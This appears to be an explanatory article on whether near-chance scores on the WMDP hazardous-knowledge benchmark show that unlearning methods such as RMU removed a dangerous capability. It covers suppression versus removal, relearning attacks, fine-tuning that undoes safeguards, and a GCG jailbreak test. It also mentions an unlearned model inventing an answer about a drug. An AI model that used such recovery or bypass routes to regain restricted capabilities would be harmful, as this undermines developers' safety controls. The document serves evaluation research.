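# Question sets about hazardous subjects as evidence that an AI model has lost a restricted capability

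## What would it mean for a restricted capability to be gone?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up many abilities in training that nobody set out to give them. A restricted capability is an ability that a developer has decided a model should not have. The standard example is giving working help with a biological weapon. To check that such a capability is gone, developers and researchers often use exam-style questions classified under the matching subject, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or chemistry. The main example is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of 2024. When a model's score falls to about what guessing would earn, researchers often take the result as evidence that the capability is gone. How good that evidence is depends first on what "gone" means, and people use the word for several quite different conditions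 of a model.

### How abilities get in, and two ways of keeping them out

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers set those numbers by running text through the model and having it predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After every batch of text an algorithm shifts the weights slightly, in whatever direction would have made the actual text more probable. In symbols, training pushes down the loss

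$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Text about chemistry is easier to predict for a model whose weights encode some chemistry, so after enough text the weights encode a good deal of it. None of it sits in a place of its own. A database has a row that an engineer can find and delete; a model, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, has nothing of the kind.

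A model's knowledge, skill and willingness are different things. In baking, knowledge includes the fact that very hot water kills yeast. Skill is the ability to work out what went wrong from a few messages with someone whose dough will not rise. It draws on facts, but it also takes noticing which fact matters and dropping a wrong first guess. Willingness determines whether the model answers at all, and developers shape it in later rounds of training that reward the model for declining certain requests. A restricted capability is usually a skill, because the developer is worried about somebody getting help that works. A set of exam questions mostly measures knowledge, and only as far as the model is willing to answer.

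Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training can leave the underlying facts and skill in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (brief extra training on chosen text) are consistently enough to undo the existing protections on models whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies. Developers therefore have reason to want a model that lacks the facts and skill, rather than one trained only to refuse.

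Data filtering keeps a model from learning a restricted capability by leaving documents on the subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues listed terms that suggest the subject and flagged every document that contained two or more of them. In the main training run they dropped all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the total. For the last stage of training they also tried a less strict version, in which a second, smaller model checked the flagged documents and the ones it classified as harmless were put back. The drawback is that the developer has to decide to filter before training starts, and a model that already exists would have to be retrained from scratch.

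Unlearning changes a finished model to remove targeted knowledge while keeping the rest. As Lizzo and Heck (2026) recount in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, the idea came from privacy law. Individuals wanted their data out of trained systems, and retraining a whole system for every request costs far too much. The crudest method reverses training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss described above on the documents the model should forget. Lizzo and Heck call such methods notoriously unstable at scale because they tend to damage unrelated abilities. Later methods therefore add text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

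### Failing a test and lacking an ability

If a model fails the questions after one of these procedures, whether it lacks the ability depends on what it means to have one. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow an answer from the philosophy of human action. Roughly, a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried".

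On the more careful version, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (such as the wording of the prompt and the way software picks tokens from the model's predictions), it succeeds at X across a range of cases whenever trying to do X best explains its output. "Trying" here does not imply that the model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural check for trying, in which the output should change with the parts of the input that matter for X and stay the same when other parts change. For an addition problem, the answer should change if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question gets 23 + 34 right but fails the check because its answer stays the same when the numbers change.

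This definition requires success only under *some* conditions, so a model that does well in any fair set-up has the ability. A low score in one set-up therefore doesn't show that the ability is missing. In Harding and Sharadin's running example, a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but nobody would say he has lost the ability. The definition also includes the condition "if it tried". A model that picks option B for every question, or declines them all, has not tried in the required sense, so its wrong answers don't show how well it would do if it tried.

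So a failed test has two readings. On one, the model no longer holds what the capability needs, and getting it back would cost about as much as teaching it afresh. That is removal. On the other, the model still holds what the capability needs and does not show it under the conditions of the test, which is suppression. (Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, for taking data out of the training set, and "suppression" for keeping content out of the outputs.)

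*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates suppression in a network small enough to analyze completely. The network compresses a list of features into a shorter internal code and then rebuilds the list from it. The experimenters trained the rebuilding half to stop reporting one feature, B, and left the encoding half unchanged. They then brought B back by adjusting only the bias on its output, a constant that the network adds at the last step. The experiment establishes that a network can keep an intact internal record of a feature while its output for that feature is near zero, though it doesn't show how often this happens in large language models.

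Harding and Sharadin themselves raise a problem for the conditional account. If refusal training were so thorough that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would say the ability was gone, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Philosophers have a repair (roughly, the attempt must be something practically open to the agent), but for safety purposes it matters more who can alter the model. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as, strictly speaking, a different model from the original, but they accept that if a very small amount of fine-tuning produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original had it.

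### Four standards

All this suggests grading claims of absence by how much someone may do to the model before the claim fails. From weakest to strongest:

1. Not shown on the test. The model fails the questions in the form in which the testers put them.
2. Not shown under hard prompting. The model fails however anyone words or arranges the request, with the weights left as they are.
3. Not cheaply restored by further training. Bringing the ability back takes about as much data and computation as teaching it to a model that never had it.
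4. Indistinguishable from a model that never learned it, in its outputs and on the inside.

Suppression can satisfy standard 1, and good suppression can satisfy standard 2. Removal begins at standard 3. A July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, uses a similar scale with three levels: behavioural suppression, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, meaning that the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. Its top level is the same as the top standard here. Its middle level is hard to use as a pass mark because "weakened" could mean almost anything, whereas a tester can measure how much retraining it takes to restore the capability.

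### A forgotten author, four times over

The standards diverge most clearly in a harmless case. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write twenty questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned other models on all of this material, then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while keeping the rest. Because the authors do not exist, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. It is also easy to fine-tune a second model on only the authors to be kept, which provides a comparison that real cases seldom allow.

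One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City in 1956. Suppose a developer uses an unlearning method to remove information about this author from a model, and the model now gives a wrong name or says it has no information. That meets standard 1, but it is weak evidence that the information is gone. Maini and colleagues ask how anyone would know that the information is no longer in a model if the model simply abstains whenever a certain person comes up.

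For standard 2, the tester changes the form of the exchange. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) did this with the question about the Kuwaiti author and similar questions, and found that standard unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers. When the model needed to produce only the key word, it got it right about nine times in ten. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, make the same point with a real person, Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. Some methods add false facts without removing the true one. In their illustration, a model trained this way answers "Berlin" when asked an open question about where Wattenbach was born, but says yes when asked whether it was Rantzau and picks Rantzau from a list of three towns.

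Standard 3 adds further training, and the result depends heavily on what text the trainer has. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used a planted secret in place of an author. After an edit, the model no longer gave the secret. One step of training on the secret itself brought it back, but fifty steps on related background text that never showed the secret left its probability below 0.0026. The paper concludes that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. It also reports that a probe (a small detector trained on the model's internal activity) still detected the secret perfectly after the edit. The step count alone would be weaker evidence, because any model may learn a short string quickly. A fast return is meaningful only when compared with how long a model that never held the string would take to learn it.

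One way around that problem is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten material and ask about the rest. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that training on a few forgotten entities can revive others left out of the training, and suggests that unlearning had closed off a common pathway which the retraining reopens. If training on three other authors brings back the name of the one from Kuwait City, the name must still have been in the model, because the new training data did not contain it. This is much better evidence of suppression than how quickly the model relearns. It is also worse for the developer, because an attacker would not need to have the missing facts already.

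Standard 4 compares the altered model with the one that never met the author. TOFU does this through a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question $q$, take a reworded correct answer $\tilde{a}$ and five wrong answers in the same style, and compute

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)},$$

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. If the wrong names average 0.02 and the right one gets 0.10 (made-up figures), $R$ is 0.2 and the model still leans heavily towards the truth, whatever it prints. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then compares the spread of such ratios in the unlearned model with the spread in the never-taught one. The resulting p-value is the "forget quality", and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

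None of the methods that Maini and colleagues first tried made the model forget effectively. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 on the two-author task. Forget quality is a p-value, so a high score means only that the test found no difference between this model and one that never learned the material. The task has just forty questions, too few to detect a small difference. A bigger problem is that the method leaves the main model's weights unchanged. As Lizzo and Heck describe it, the method trains an assistant model on the forget data and subtracts the assistant's predictions from the main model's whenever the main model answers. Anyone who has the main model's weights can recover the original model, including its knowledge of the two authors, simply by leaving out the assistant. A system can therefore score almost perfectly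 on what looks like the strictest standard and still fail standard 3, so standard 4 has to cover the inside of the model as well as its answers.

Suppressing an answer too strongly also reveals that a model was once trained on it. A model never trained on the Kuwaiti author would still give the right name an ordinary, small probability. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured how far unlearned models were from the retrained model on TOFU, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. Methods that steer the model back towards its earlier state ended at about 0.1, while methods that push down the probability of forbidden answers ended between 0.7 and 1.2. The second group would still do very well on a test that only checks whether the right answer has disappeared.

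Researchers also disagree about how a model that never learned a fact would respond when asked about it. Sun and colleagues define success as matching the uncertainty of a model trained without the fact. They treat refusal as a sign of that uncertainty, since a well-behaved model responds that it has no answer when it has none. Their method reaches a refusal rate above 90%. Maini and colleagues' concern about abstaining applies directly to that figure. Removal and suppression can both produce refusals, so a refusal supports a claim of removal only alongside other kinds of evidence.

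### The ideal comparison and its limits

Researchers' "gold standard" is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. This standard is apt when the data describe an invented author, but such retraining is mostly impractical for a large commercial model. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that outsiders often cannot get the training data, and that retraining would be very expensive even with it. Researchers usually use two sets of questions instead. The model's score should fall on the "forget" questions but not on the "retain" questions.

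A deeper objection from Bogen and colleagues is that retraining guarantees only the absence of particular documents. A model trained without one phone number may still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. If developers remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman they can find, pictures of people in Spiderman costumes may remain. Also excluding comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would badly damage the model's other abilities. Knowledge about the author from Kuwait City comes only from the documents about that author, but a model could piece together a skill from documents that nobody thought to exclude. It could then match the never-taught comparison exactly while both models had the skill. The claim that a model never learned a skill is therefore only as strong as the developer's account of what the skill depends on.

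### Which standard for which model

A company that serves its model through an interface keeps the weights private, so users can change only what they type. Standard 2 is therefore the natural one to apply, and suppressing the capability may be enough to meet it. Software around the model can also help. Harding and Sharadin consider a content filter that catches every harmful output. With this filter, the system as a whole lacks the ability, although the model inside it does not. If the company offers customers fine-tuning, or if somebody steals the weights, standard 2 no longer covers everything people can do to the model.

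For a model with published weights, standard 3 is the minimum that makes sense. Anyone can retrain such a model without a filter or monitor to stop them, and if an afternoon of fine-tuning can undo a protection, it delays an attacker by only that long. Standard 4 is useful as a yardstick because it lets a tester compare the effort of restoring the ability with the effort of teaching it afresh. Standard 1 is adequate only where nobody is trying to extract the ability, for instance where the concern is that a model will volunteer something by accident. Published results often don't make clear which of these situations they are meant for. According to Thaker and colleagues, most unlearning papers do not state what sort of attacker the forgetting should withstand.

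A model that does well on standard 3 can still help someone do harm. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted long retraining on the missing subject, but they could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, as it would be by a search tool. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but had not removed the models' ability to work with them.

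## What is a hazardous-knowledge question set, and why was a low score taken as evidence?

The most direct way to test a model for a dangerous skill would be to give it the dangerous task. Few people can do that safely, and publishing the task would help attackers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, add that companies' own tests were private, manual and limited to a few scenarios, which held back outside research on reducing the risk. They instead created a public multiple-choice exam on weapons-related knowledge. It has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. A group of academics and technical consultants wrote it, at a cost of more than $200,000. Li and colleagues intended it to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to grade methods that try to remove it.

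### From threat models to questions

The question writers began with threat models, step-by-step accounts of how an attack could happen and where a language model might help. The biological model starts with an idea, moves through a cycle of designing, building and testing an agent and learning from the result, and ends with release. The writers then chose areas of biology that are relevant to these steps and already covered in open sources, such as the history of weapons programmes or laboratory methods for studying viruses. They deliberately limited their coverage of some steps, and wrote nothing about release, for example, beyond what the historical questions cover.

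The cybersecurity model divides an attack into four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in. About 1,240 of the 1,987 questions concern the second stage, in which an attacker finds a software weakness and writes code to exploit it, and only 20 concern the first. Li and colleagues emphasized the second stage because it is often the hardest for a human attacker and because AI models are good at sifting large amounts of unstructured data. Many of these questions ask what a piece of code or a captured packet of network traffic does, so they require reasoning as well as recall. Even GPT-4, the strongest AI model in the comparison, answered only 55.3% of the cyber questions correctly, against 82.2% in biology. A low cyber score can therefore result from weak reasoning about code as easily as from missing facts.

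The chemistry questions cover the stages of a chemical weapon, from buying materials to production, purification, transport and use. The largest group, 127 of the 408 questions, covers general properties of the substances.

A test made of the most dangerous facts would itself serve as a manual, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The first is general science, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The third is instructions for making a weapon, which a model should not have. WMDP covers the second level, expert knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the most dangerous material.

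Suppose a bakery wants to find out, without revealing its secret croissant recipe, whether a model knows it. The bakery could ask how yeast dough behaves, which a baker learns on the way to croissants (a precursor). It could ask about Danish pastry, which resembles croissants but is not part of the recipe (a neighbour). Or it could ask how to fold cold butter into dough, which is a step in the recipe (a component). A model that cannot explain the folding cannot walk a beginner through the whole recipe. Ignorance of Danish pastry is much weaker evidence, because it only makes ignorance of croissants more likely. Li and colleagues expect that removing the milder knowledge will reduce the hazard in all three cases, but this expectation is better founded for components and necessary precursors than for neighbours.

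At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The project then removed any question that an expert flagged as too sensitive to publish. Two more experts reviewed each question in biology and chemistry, the subjects of most concern, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls. This screening removed 122 biology questions. WMDP therefore excludes, by design, the knowledge its makers most want models to lack, so a score on it is only indirect evidence about that knowledge.

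### How WMDP scores an answer

The prompt consists of a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer". There are no worked examples. The model gives every token that could come next a number, its logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The scoring software looks only at the logits of the four letters and takes the highest as the model's answer:

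$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A, B, C, D\}} z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of letter $k$ and $\hat{y}$ is the letter recorded. The score is the share of questions on which $\hat{y}$ matches the answer key. Random guessing earns 25%, the chance level. Because small changes in wording can shift a model's answers, Li and colleagues used a standard software package that fixes the prompt.

A model cannot refuse to answer under this procedure, because the software compares only the four answer letters, even when the most likely next word is the start of an apology. A low WMDP score is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than a refusal in a chat window, where the model may have refused a question it could have answered correctly. However, the test never requires an explanation, and it counts the most probable letter the same way whether its lead over the others is small or large.

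### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published the questions together with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Most training targets the model's output, but RMU targets these activations. It trains the model so that they become useless on hazardous text and stay the same on other text.

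The procedure runs as follows.

1. Make two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and RMU alters the other.
2. Choose a fairly early layer $\ell$. Li and colleagues settled on layer 7 for one of their models and layer 15 for a larger one.
3. Draw a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, as long as the list of activations, and scale it to length 1. This is the vector $\mathbf{u}$, and it stays the same from start to finish.
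4. Run a passage from the forget corpus through the altered copy and compute the forget loss.
5. Run a passage of ordinary text through both copies and compute the retain loss.
6. Add the two losses, shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and go back to step 4 with new passages.

The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

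Here $D_{\text{forget}}$ is the forget corpus, $x_f$ is a passage from it, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the passage and $t$ is one of those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the altered copy's activations at layer $\ell$ for that token, and $c$ is a fixed number that sets the target's size. The double bars with the small 2s give the squared distance between two lists (subtract entry by entry, square the differences, add them up), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages. If the lists had only two numbers, $\mathbf{u}$ might be (0.6, 0.8). With $c$ at 6.5, the target is (3.9, 5.2), and a token whose activations are (1, 0) adds $2.9^2 + 5.2^2 \approx 35$ to the sum. Training lowers the loss by moving the activations for every token in the hazardous passages towards that one arbitrary point.

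The retain loss has the same form with a different target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $D_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary text, $x_r$ a passage from it, $L_r$ its length in tokens and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ the frozen copy's activations at the same layer. The loss grows as the altered copy drifts away from the original on harmless text. RMU minimises the weighted sum

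$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

in which $\alpha$ sets how much a given amount of drift costs. The values in the experiments were large, between 350 and 1,600. At the start the two copies are identical and the retain loss is zero, so the first updates serve forgetting alone, and the second term begins to pull only once harmless text has suffered.

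RMU takes little compute because it updates weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, for at most 500 batches of text that alternate between biology and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues left out chemistry because they were unsure that the safety gained would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities.

Li and colleagues explain that RMU makes a model fail an exam because activations on hazardous text become so large that later layers can't process them. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's, but further experiments indicated that their size caused the effect and that a random direction worked equally well. Neither of RMU's losses refers to any fact or answer. RMU changes how the model processes hazardous text, and its formulas don't establish whether the facts disappear or only become unreachable.

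RMU does not train on the WMDP questions, because Li and colleagues wanted forgetting to spread from a sample of documents to the whole subject. For the cybersecurity forget corpus, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive detail, and kept those rated 9 or more. For biology they used papers from PubMed, the database of medical research, including the papers the experts had used to write the questions. A fall in the biology score therefore shows that forgetting spreads from a paper to questions about that paper. It would be stronger evidence of forgetting across the subject if the corpus and the questions came from separate sources. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also prepared harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them, because text so similar to the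 forget corpus tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

### What happened to the scores

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three openly available chat models: Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. To see what else changed, they used MMLU, a general knowledge test with four-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. The scores before and after, in per cent, were:

| Model | Biology | Cyber | Chemistry (not targeted) | MMLU |
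|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Older unlearning methods did far worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of them in biology, lowered the model's biology score only to 43.8%. It also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU lowered it by less than a quarter of a point.

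The last two columns show that RMU had an effect specific to text about biology and cybersecurity, and did not simply break the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The overall score on MMLU, which has the same format and scoring, barely changed, although the scores on its virology and computer security sections fell steeply. The chemistry questions are an even closer comparison because they come from the same benchmark as the biology and cybersecurity questions, and Zephyr's score on them was exactly the same before and after RMU.

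How near to chance is "near chance"? A model that guessed blindly at 1,273 biology questions would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% nineteen times out of twenty, and for the cyber questions the range is narrower still. All six of the lowered scores lie above these ranges. A rough correction for guessing gives a feel for what is left. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

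$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

By this formula, Zephyr-7B went from knowing about 52% of the biology answers to about 8%, and from 25% of the cybersecurity answers to 4%. The formula is crude, since real test-takers also eliminate options and pick up hints. Still, it shows that most of the measured knowledge no longer appeared in the model's answers, and that the model had known much less about cybersecurity to begin with.

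### From a low score to a missing ability

Li and colleagues put the inference in one sentence. Models with a low score, they write, "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. A model needs certain knowledge to help somebody build a weapon.
2. A model that has this knowledge also has most of the milder knowledge around it.
3. A model that has the milder knowledge picks the right letters on WMDP.
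4. This model does not pick the right letters.

A low score was taken to mean that a model probably lacks hazardous knowledge and so cannot give dangerous help. Li and colleagues do not call a high-scoring model unsafe, because it may know every fact and still be unable to put the facts together in the sequence that a weapon requires. They suggest that a score above some threshold could trigger a fuller examination, for instance by biosecurity experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. Used this way, WMDP is a screening test, and models with low scores are not examined further. Wrongly clearing a low-scoring model therefore does more harm than wrongly suspecting a high-scoring one.

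A common objection to the first premise is that the real obstacle to a biological weapon is materials and equipment, not knowledge. Li and colleagues answer that automated laboratories and outsourcing may lower that obstacle, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it, and that knowing about worse agents raises the expected harm whatever the other obstacles are. These are reasons to think knowledge matters, but the argument from a low score needs only the weaker claim that someone with no knowledge can't give help that works, which is hard to dispute.

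The second premise concerns the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. It assumes that a model without this milder knowledge also lacks the more hazardous knowledge. People usually learn the milder material first, and a training corpus that contains the worst documents will generally contain the milder ones too. The premise is therefore plausible for a model straight out of ordinary training. It is less obviously true of a model that has since been edited with a corpus of chosen documents, because the edit may affect the milder knowledge and leave the rest.

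Editing does even more damage to the third premise. Write "absent" for the case in which the model lacks the knowledge and "present" for the case in which it still has it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{low})}{P(\text{present} \mid \text{low})} = \frac{P(\text{low} \mid \text{absent})}{P(\text{low} \mid \text{present})} \times \frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{present})}.$$

The first fraction on the right gives the strength of the evidence, and it depends mostly on its denominator, which is how often a model that has the knowledge would score low anyway. In an invented example, the odds before the test are even, and a model without the knowledge scores low 95% of the time. If an ordinary model with the knowledge scores low only 2% of the time, a low score raises the odds of absence to nearly 48 to 1. But suppose somebody has altered the model and tuned its settings specifically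 to lower the score. If half of such models would score low while still having the knowledge, the same result gives odds of less than 2 to 1.

The claim about low scorers is therefore sound for models in general but much weaker for unlearned models, to which people most often apply it. Li and colleagues recognized this problem. They wrote that a model may contain more knowledge than its output reveals, and they ran three further checks.

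### The three checks

The 122 withheld biology questions served as a private test. If WMDP is a fair stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, a model's public score should match its private one. Li and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, and the two scores were similar to each other both before and after RMU. This supports part of the second premise, because the effect extended beyond the published questions. With only 122 questions, though, a score near chance has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones, possibly from some of the same papers, and have the same four-choice format. Li and colleagues cite this result as evidence that models with low scores are less capable of malicious use, but they measured only whether a model that scores low on one set of questions also scores low on another.

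For the second check, Li and colleagues looked inside the unlearned models for answers that the output did not show. They used linear probes, which multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and pick one of the four answer letters. They trained probes at every layer on half of the biology and cyber questions and tested them on the other half. If a model had worked out the right answer internally but not printed it, a probe would have had a fair chance of detecting it. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does not merely mask the information.

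The result is evidence against one kind of suppression, in which the model computes the answer as before and blocks it at the last step. It is weaker evidence against suppression that begins earlier. RMU garbles the activations at an early layer, and all later layers compute from that garbled input. If later layers hold facts that they can use only on clean input, those facts would not affect the activations, so a probe that reads the activations would miss them even though they were still in the weights.

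For the third check, Li and colleagues used GCG, an automated attack that tries different strings of tokens at the end of a prompt until the model begins its reply with a chosen phrase. They took one biology question and one cyber question, removed the answer options, and reworded the questions so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG overcame the original model's refusal in fewer than 50 steps. It had still failed against the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful graphics processor, and the model's replies were gibberish.

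The large gap between 50 steps and 2,500 shows that RMU differs from refusal training. The gap is weak evidence that no prompt would work, because the experiment, which Li and colleagues describe as qualitative, covers one method of attack, one model and two questions. The edited model's gibberish contains repeated fragments of words, which suggest damaged processing and fit Li and colleagues' account of how RMU works. A model that had never read about the subject would produce a fluent wrong answer or say that it did not know, so the gibberish would reveal the edit on the strictest of the four standards.

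### What Li and colleagues conceded, and what the announcement claimed

Li and colleagues themselves raise the main doubt, which is that RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it, since it changes only three layers. Their threat model also assumes a company that keeps the weights private. The company may let customers fine-tune the model, but it can apply RMU afterward, just before deploying the result. Training after RMU was outside this threat model, but they tested it anyway on a related model, and the cyber score recovered.

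Li and colleagues also describe the limits of their benchmark, WMDP. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may score well from memory without understanding. Multiple-choice questions can miss hazards that only appear when a model carries out a task from beginning to end, and they don't show whether a model would give a user its knowledge in a helpful form at the right moment. The benchmark is also fixed while the threats change. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone may give a false sense of safety.

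The Center for AI Safety made a stronger claim in its public announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*. It said that existing safeguards only teach a model to suppress or refuse, whereas unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". The announcement accompanied the first release and the earlier form of the method, and it cited two findings in support, the fall to chance and the failed attack. Neither finding justifies the word "altogether". A score at chance meets only the weakest of the four standards, and one failed attack is only slight evidence on the second, which concerns hard prompting. A claim that the knowledge has left the model must meet at least the third standard, which concerns further training, and the result of the retraining experiment was evidence against the claim.

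### The score as a measure of forgetting in 2026

Despite the caveats, the score became the usual measure of forgetting. Two years later, papers on new unlearning methods still report a lower WMDP score as stronger forgetting. *SAUL* (2026) calls accuracy on the biology and cyber questions a measure of "residual hazardous knowledge". *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the two accuracies into one figure, called "Forget Acc", by taking the square root of the average of their squares. RMU's scores of 31.2% and 28.2% on Zephyr would give a "Forget Acc" of 29.7%.

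Papers disagree about what a perfect result would be. According to *TULIP* (2026), unlearning is more effective the closer the score is to 25%, which makes sense because a model that never learned the subject would have to guess. Other papers treat lower scores as better, with no floor. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used harmless practice sets that Li and colleagues had released alongside WMDP, in which a model has to forget physics, law or economics. Their best method scored between 14.2% and 15.3%, which they present as the strongest forgetting in the comparison. Guessing would almost never produce a score so far below 25% on sets of several hundred questions. To score that low, a model has to avoid the right answers, which usually takes some information about which answers are right, so a score of 14% may well be a sign that the model still has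 the knowledge.

Researchers also use the score to hold forgetting constant when they compare methods. *SAUL* tunes several methods to an average WMDP score near 25%, with differences of less than half a percentage point. The paper calls this comparable forgetting at the level of the benchmark, and then ranks the methods by how much general knowledge survives. *SAUL*'s own method kept an MMLU score of 54.2%, while a rival designed to resist relearning came last with 41.4%. The rival may have made the model harder to retrain, since this can vary between models with the same WMDP score, but the ranking doesn't take that into account.

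Researchers also use the score to search for new methods. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) had a language model propose loss functions for unlearning, trained a model with each, and kept and varied the ones that best balanced forgetting and general ability. For WMDP, they report forgetting as 1 minus the accuracy on the biology questions, so blind guessing gives 0.75. Their best loss function reached exactly 0.75, while MMLU fell from 65% to 53%. An older method in the same table has a forgetting score of 0.73 and an MMLU score of 26%. It would rank among the best on forgetting alone, although the model is close to guessing on both tests. Batorski and Swoboda also retrained some of their models to see how fast the score recovered, but their main WMDP table reports only forgetting and MMLU.

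*GROM* (2026) uses the same measure but departs further from the original design by naming the WMDP biology questions themselves as the material to forget. Li and colleagues had kept the questions out of the unlearning process so that a lower score would be evidence of lost knowledge of the subject beyond those questions. When the same questions serve as both forget corpus and test, a method can succeed by disrupting only the model's answers to those 1,273 questions.

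Some recent papers qualify the use of low scores as evidence. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports two methods that bring WMDP accuracy close to guessing but also lower MMLU accuracy, and concludes that a low WMDP score alone isn't enough evidence of selective forgetting. It still ranks the remaining methods by how low they score. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) also treat accuracy near 25% as the sign that unlearning worked, but they point out that it doesn't show whether the model admits what it no longer knows. A model that admits it doesn't know and one that invents answers could both score 25% on a four-choice exam. In one of their examples, they asked a model treated with RMU about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, and the model made up a description of the drug.

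## What does a multiple-choice score measure besides knowledge?

Papers on unlearning treat 25% on a four-choice exam as the score of a model that knows nothing. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) says that an accuracy close to 0.25 "indicates successful unlearning". That would be right if a model without the knowledge picked letters at random, but language models seldom do. They favour certain letters, rule out options that look unlikely and use clues in the wording, all of which can change the score.

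### How far 31.2% is from guessing

A blind guess on a four-choice question is right with probability 0.25. Over $n$ questions a guesser's score varies around 25%, and the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a guessed score on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions is about 1.2 percentage points. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on them, about five standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing. Luck alone would produce such a score less than once in a million attempts. The model got about 397 questions right, and something other than luck accounts for the 79 it got beyond the 318 expected from guessing.

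The know-or-guess formula from the previous section gives an estimate that the model still knew the answers to about 8% of the questions, or about 105. (This is more than 79 because guessing would have gotten a quarter of those 105 right anyway.) The formula assumes that a model knows each answer completely or not at all, always picks the right letter when it knows, and otherwise guesses evenly among the four.

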